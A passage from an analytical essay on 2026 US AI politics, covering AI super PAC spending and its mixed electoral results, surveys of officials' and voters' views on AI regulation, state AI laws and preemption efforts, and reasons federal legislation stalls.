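Democrats talked about technology companies far more than Republicans did, but mostly about harms other than losing control of advanced AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages critical of the industry or related to online safety in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and October. They came from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The most common theme connected technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption. Some ads warned of AI's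 dangers, but the search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so the count is a very poor measure of how many candidates campaigned on keeping advanced AI under control.

### What the money achieved

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, a figure from the writer Molly White's tracker that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports. These are some of the races that the networks contested:

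| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate, general election | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | None reported | Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat |
| Texas seat of Michael McCaul, Republican primary | About $747,000 for Chris Gober by late February | None reported | Gober won |
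| Texas 8th District, Republican primary | About $511,000 for Jessica Steinmann | None reported | Steinmann won |

The New York race accounted for 42% of the two networks' primary spending, based on totals in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost to Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent almost twice as much to help Bores as the other network spent against him. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that he was punished for regulating AI.

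The defeat may still have frightened lawmakers elsewhere. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center, told the Tribune that heavy spending makes policymakers listen to an industry and may make them afraid to anger it. Lawmakers can have this fear even if voters disagree with the industry or don't know what it wants. But Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, kept supporting an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

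In November, most Republicans in close races lost, whichever of the two networks had backed them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reports, but most of the Republicans it backed had lost too. The national swing is a simpler explanation, since Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In South Carolina, Andrews had mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline", but one result can't show whether the nickname affected the vote.

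Success rates are just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future copied its approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main network, Fairshake, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. This spending earns the gratitude of candidates who were going to win anyway, which may be worth more to a lobbyist than changing a result.

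Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local or state ballot measures. That is a sign of hostility to the AI industry, but people can also object to a data center because of its noise or their electricity bill. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 57% preferred banning a local data center to having one built under no AI-specific rules, while 38% preferred a ban when the alternative was one built with safeguards. Companies that want to build quickly might therefore gain from some regulation.

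### What officials believe

Lawmakers could oppose safety rules because they sincerely expect them to hold AI back, without any pressure from donors. The largest relevant survey is old and covers only local government. For Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 524 elected county, city and township officials answered in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI changed like this:

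| Officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues note that other events that year could have contributed. If ChatGPT was the cause, seeing more capable AI made officials want more control over it, even though they could also see more clearly what a rule might delay.

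Many officials expected AI to help innovation and still wanted it regulated. Across the survey, 62% expected AI to benefit American innovation, and 72% thought regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair would be good for the country. At least a third must have held both views.

Democrats and Republicans also gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits for the country, but differed much more on policy. Their disagreement over regulation therefore probably had less to do with their views of AI than with their views of what government should do. But the survey had no question about how rules would affect AI, so Republicans may have expected the same rule to reduce capability more than Democrats did.

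More than half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. Officials who feel poorly informed have to rely on someone else's estimate of the burden a rule would impose, and a company that would have to follow the rule is usually ready to supply one. Legislators may also be more receptive to the argument than voters are, since people with high education, income and status showed a weaker preference for safety in the seven-country conjoint experiment. Neither finding shows what members of Congress believe today. The survey predates the Trump administration's embrace of the China argument, and county commissioners hear from OpenAI's lobbyists less often than senators do.

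### State laws and the limits of the argument

The industry's most concrete demand, barring states from regulating AI, is unpopular. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey supported it, including just 20% of Republicans. Half of all voters surveyed would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

Politicians have nevertheless tried repeatedly to restrict state AI laws, usually by arguing that a patchwork of rules slows innovation. Cruz promoted limits on state AI laws in the 2025 budget package, but Congress removed the provision before passing the bill. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. So the argument has had more success in stopping Congress from adding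 rules than in persuading it to override state laws.

Polls on state rules can also have sponsors with a stake in the outcome. GBH reports that Anthropic paid for a July 2026 survey by the MassINC Polling Group in which 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a proposed AI bill. The bill would require large developers to write safety frameworks and create a commission to consider measures such as outside audits. Anthropic supports laws like this and presumably already does much of what they require, so it could gain if rivals had to do the same. Average support for nine specific rules, such as reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, was lower, at 56%.

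### Why federal law lags behind opinion

Critics of the industry prefer lobbying as the explanation. It fits the long history of the China argument and the fate of bills that polls suggest most people would support. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Tribune that money from AI super PACs would "absolutely" influence Congress. But Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the groups elect people who already share their views instead of changing anyone's mind. If Roberts is right, a senator who says that safety rules help China may have thought so before receiving any money.

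Both sides also spend money. Public First outspent its opponents in the most expensive race and its candidate lost, while Leading the Future still doesn't have the national framework it wants. Industry lobbyists do have one advantage that isn't reflected in spending totals. Supporters of a rule have to get a bill through committee, both chambers and the president, while lobbyists can keep the federal status quo by stopping it at any one of those stages.

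Lawmakers can let a popular AI bill fail without losing their seats because few voters care much about the issue. That doesn't explain why they would want it to fail, since they could just as easily pass it. Voters' low interest matters mainly because it gives lobbyists, party leaders and lawmakers' own beliefs more influence. The Texas Tribune reported in April that Republican leaders had shown no interest in federal regulation and that hundreds of AI bills had stalled. The leaders' position would have been riskier if AI decided more votes.

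Real disagreement over the rules also plays a part. When Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% an international organization and 21% AI companies. A person can want "more regulation" but oppose the only version that reaches a vote. The main proposals in Congress also differ over who should regulate AI.

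But disagreement can't be the whole explanation either. Most individual measures have majority support when pollsters describe them, and supporters of different designs could start with measures they all favor, such as incident reporting. Low salience combined with lobbying explains more of the evidence, especially the failure of milder bills. For a strict rule, such as a limit on the growth of capabilities, disagreement about the drawbacks probably matters more, because even people who want advanced AI under control can doubt that the rule is worth the delay.

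The next Congress will provide some evidence about why these bills have failed. If AI keeps rising among voters' priorities and milder bills pass despite the same lobbying, the main obstacle was probably AI's low priority among voters. If the milder bills fail again in a Congress that Democrats control, lobbying and disagreement over the bills' design are the more likely obstacles, although Trump could also veto them.
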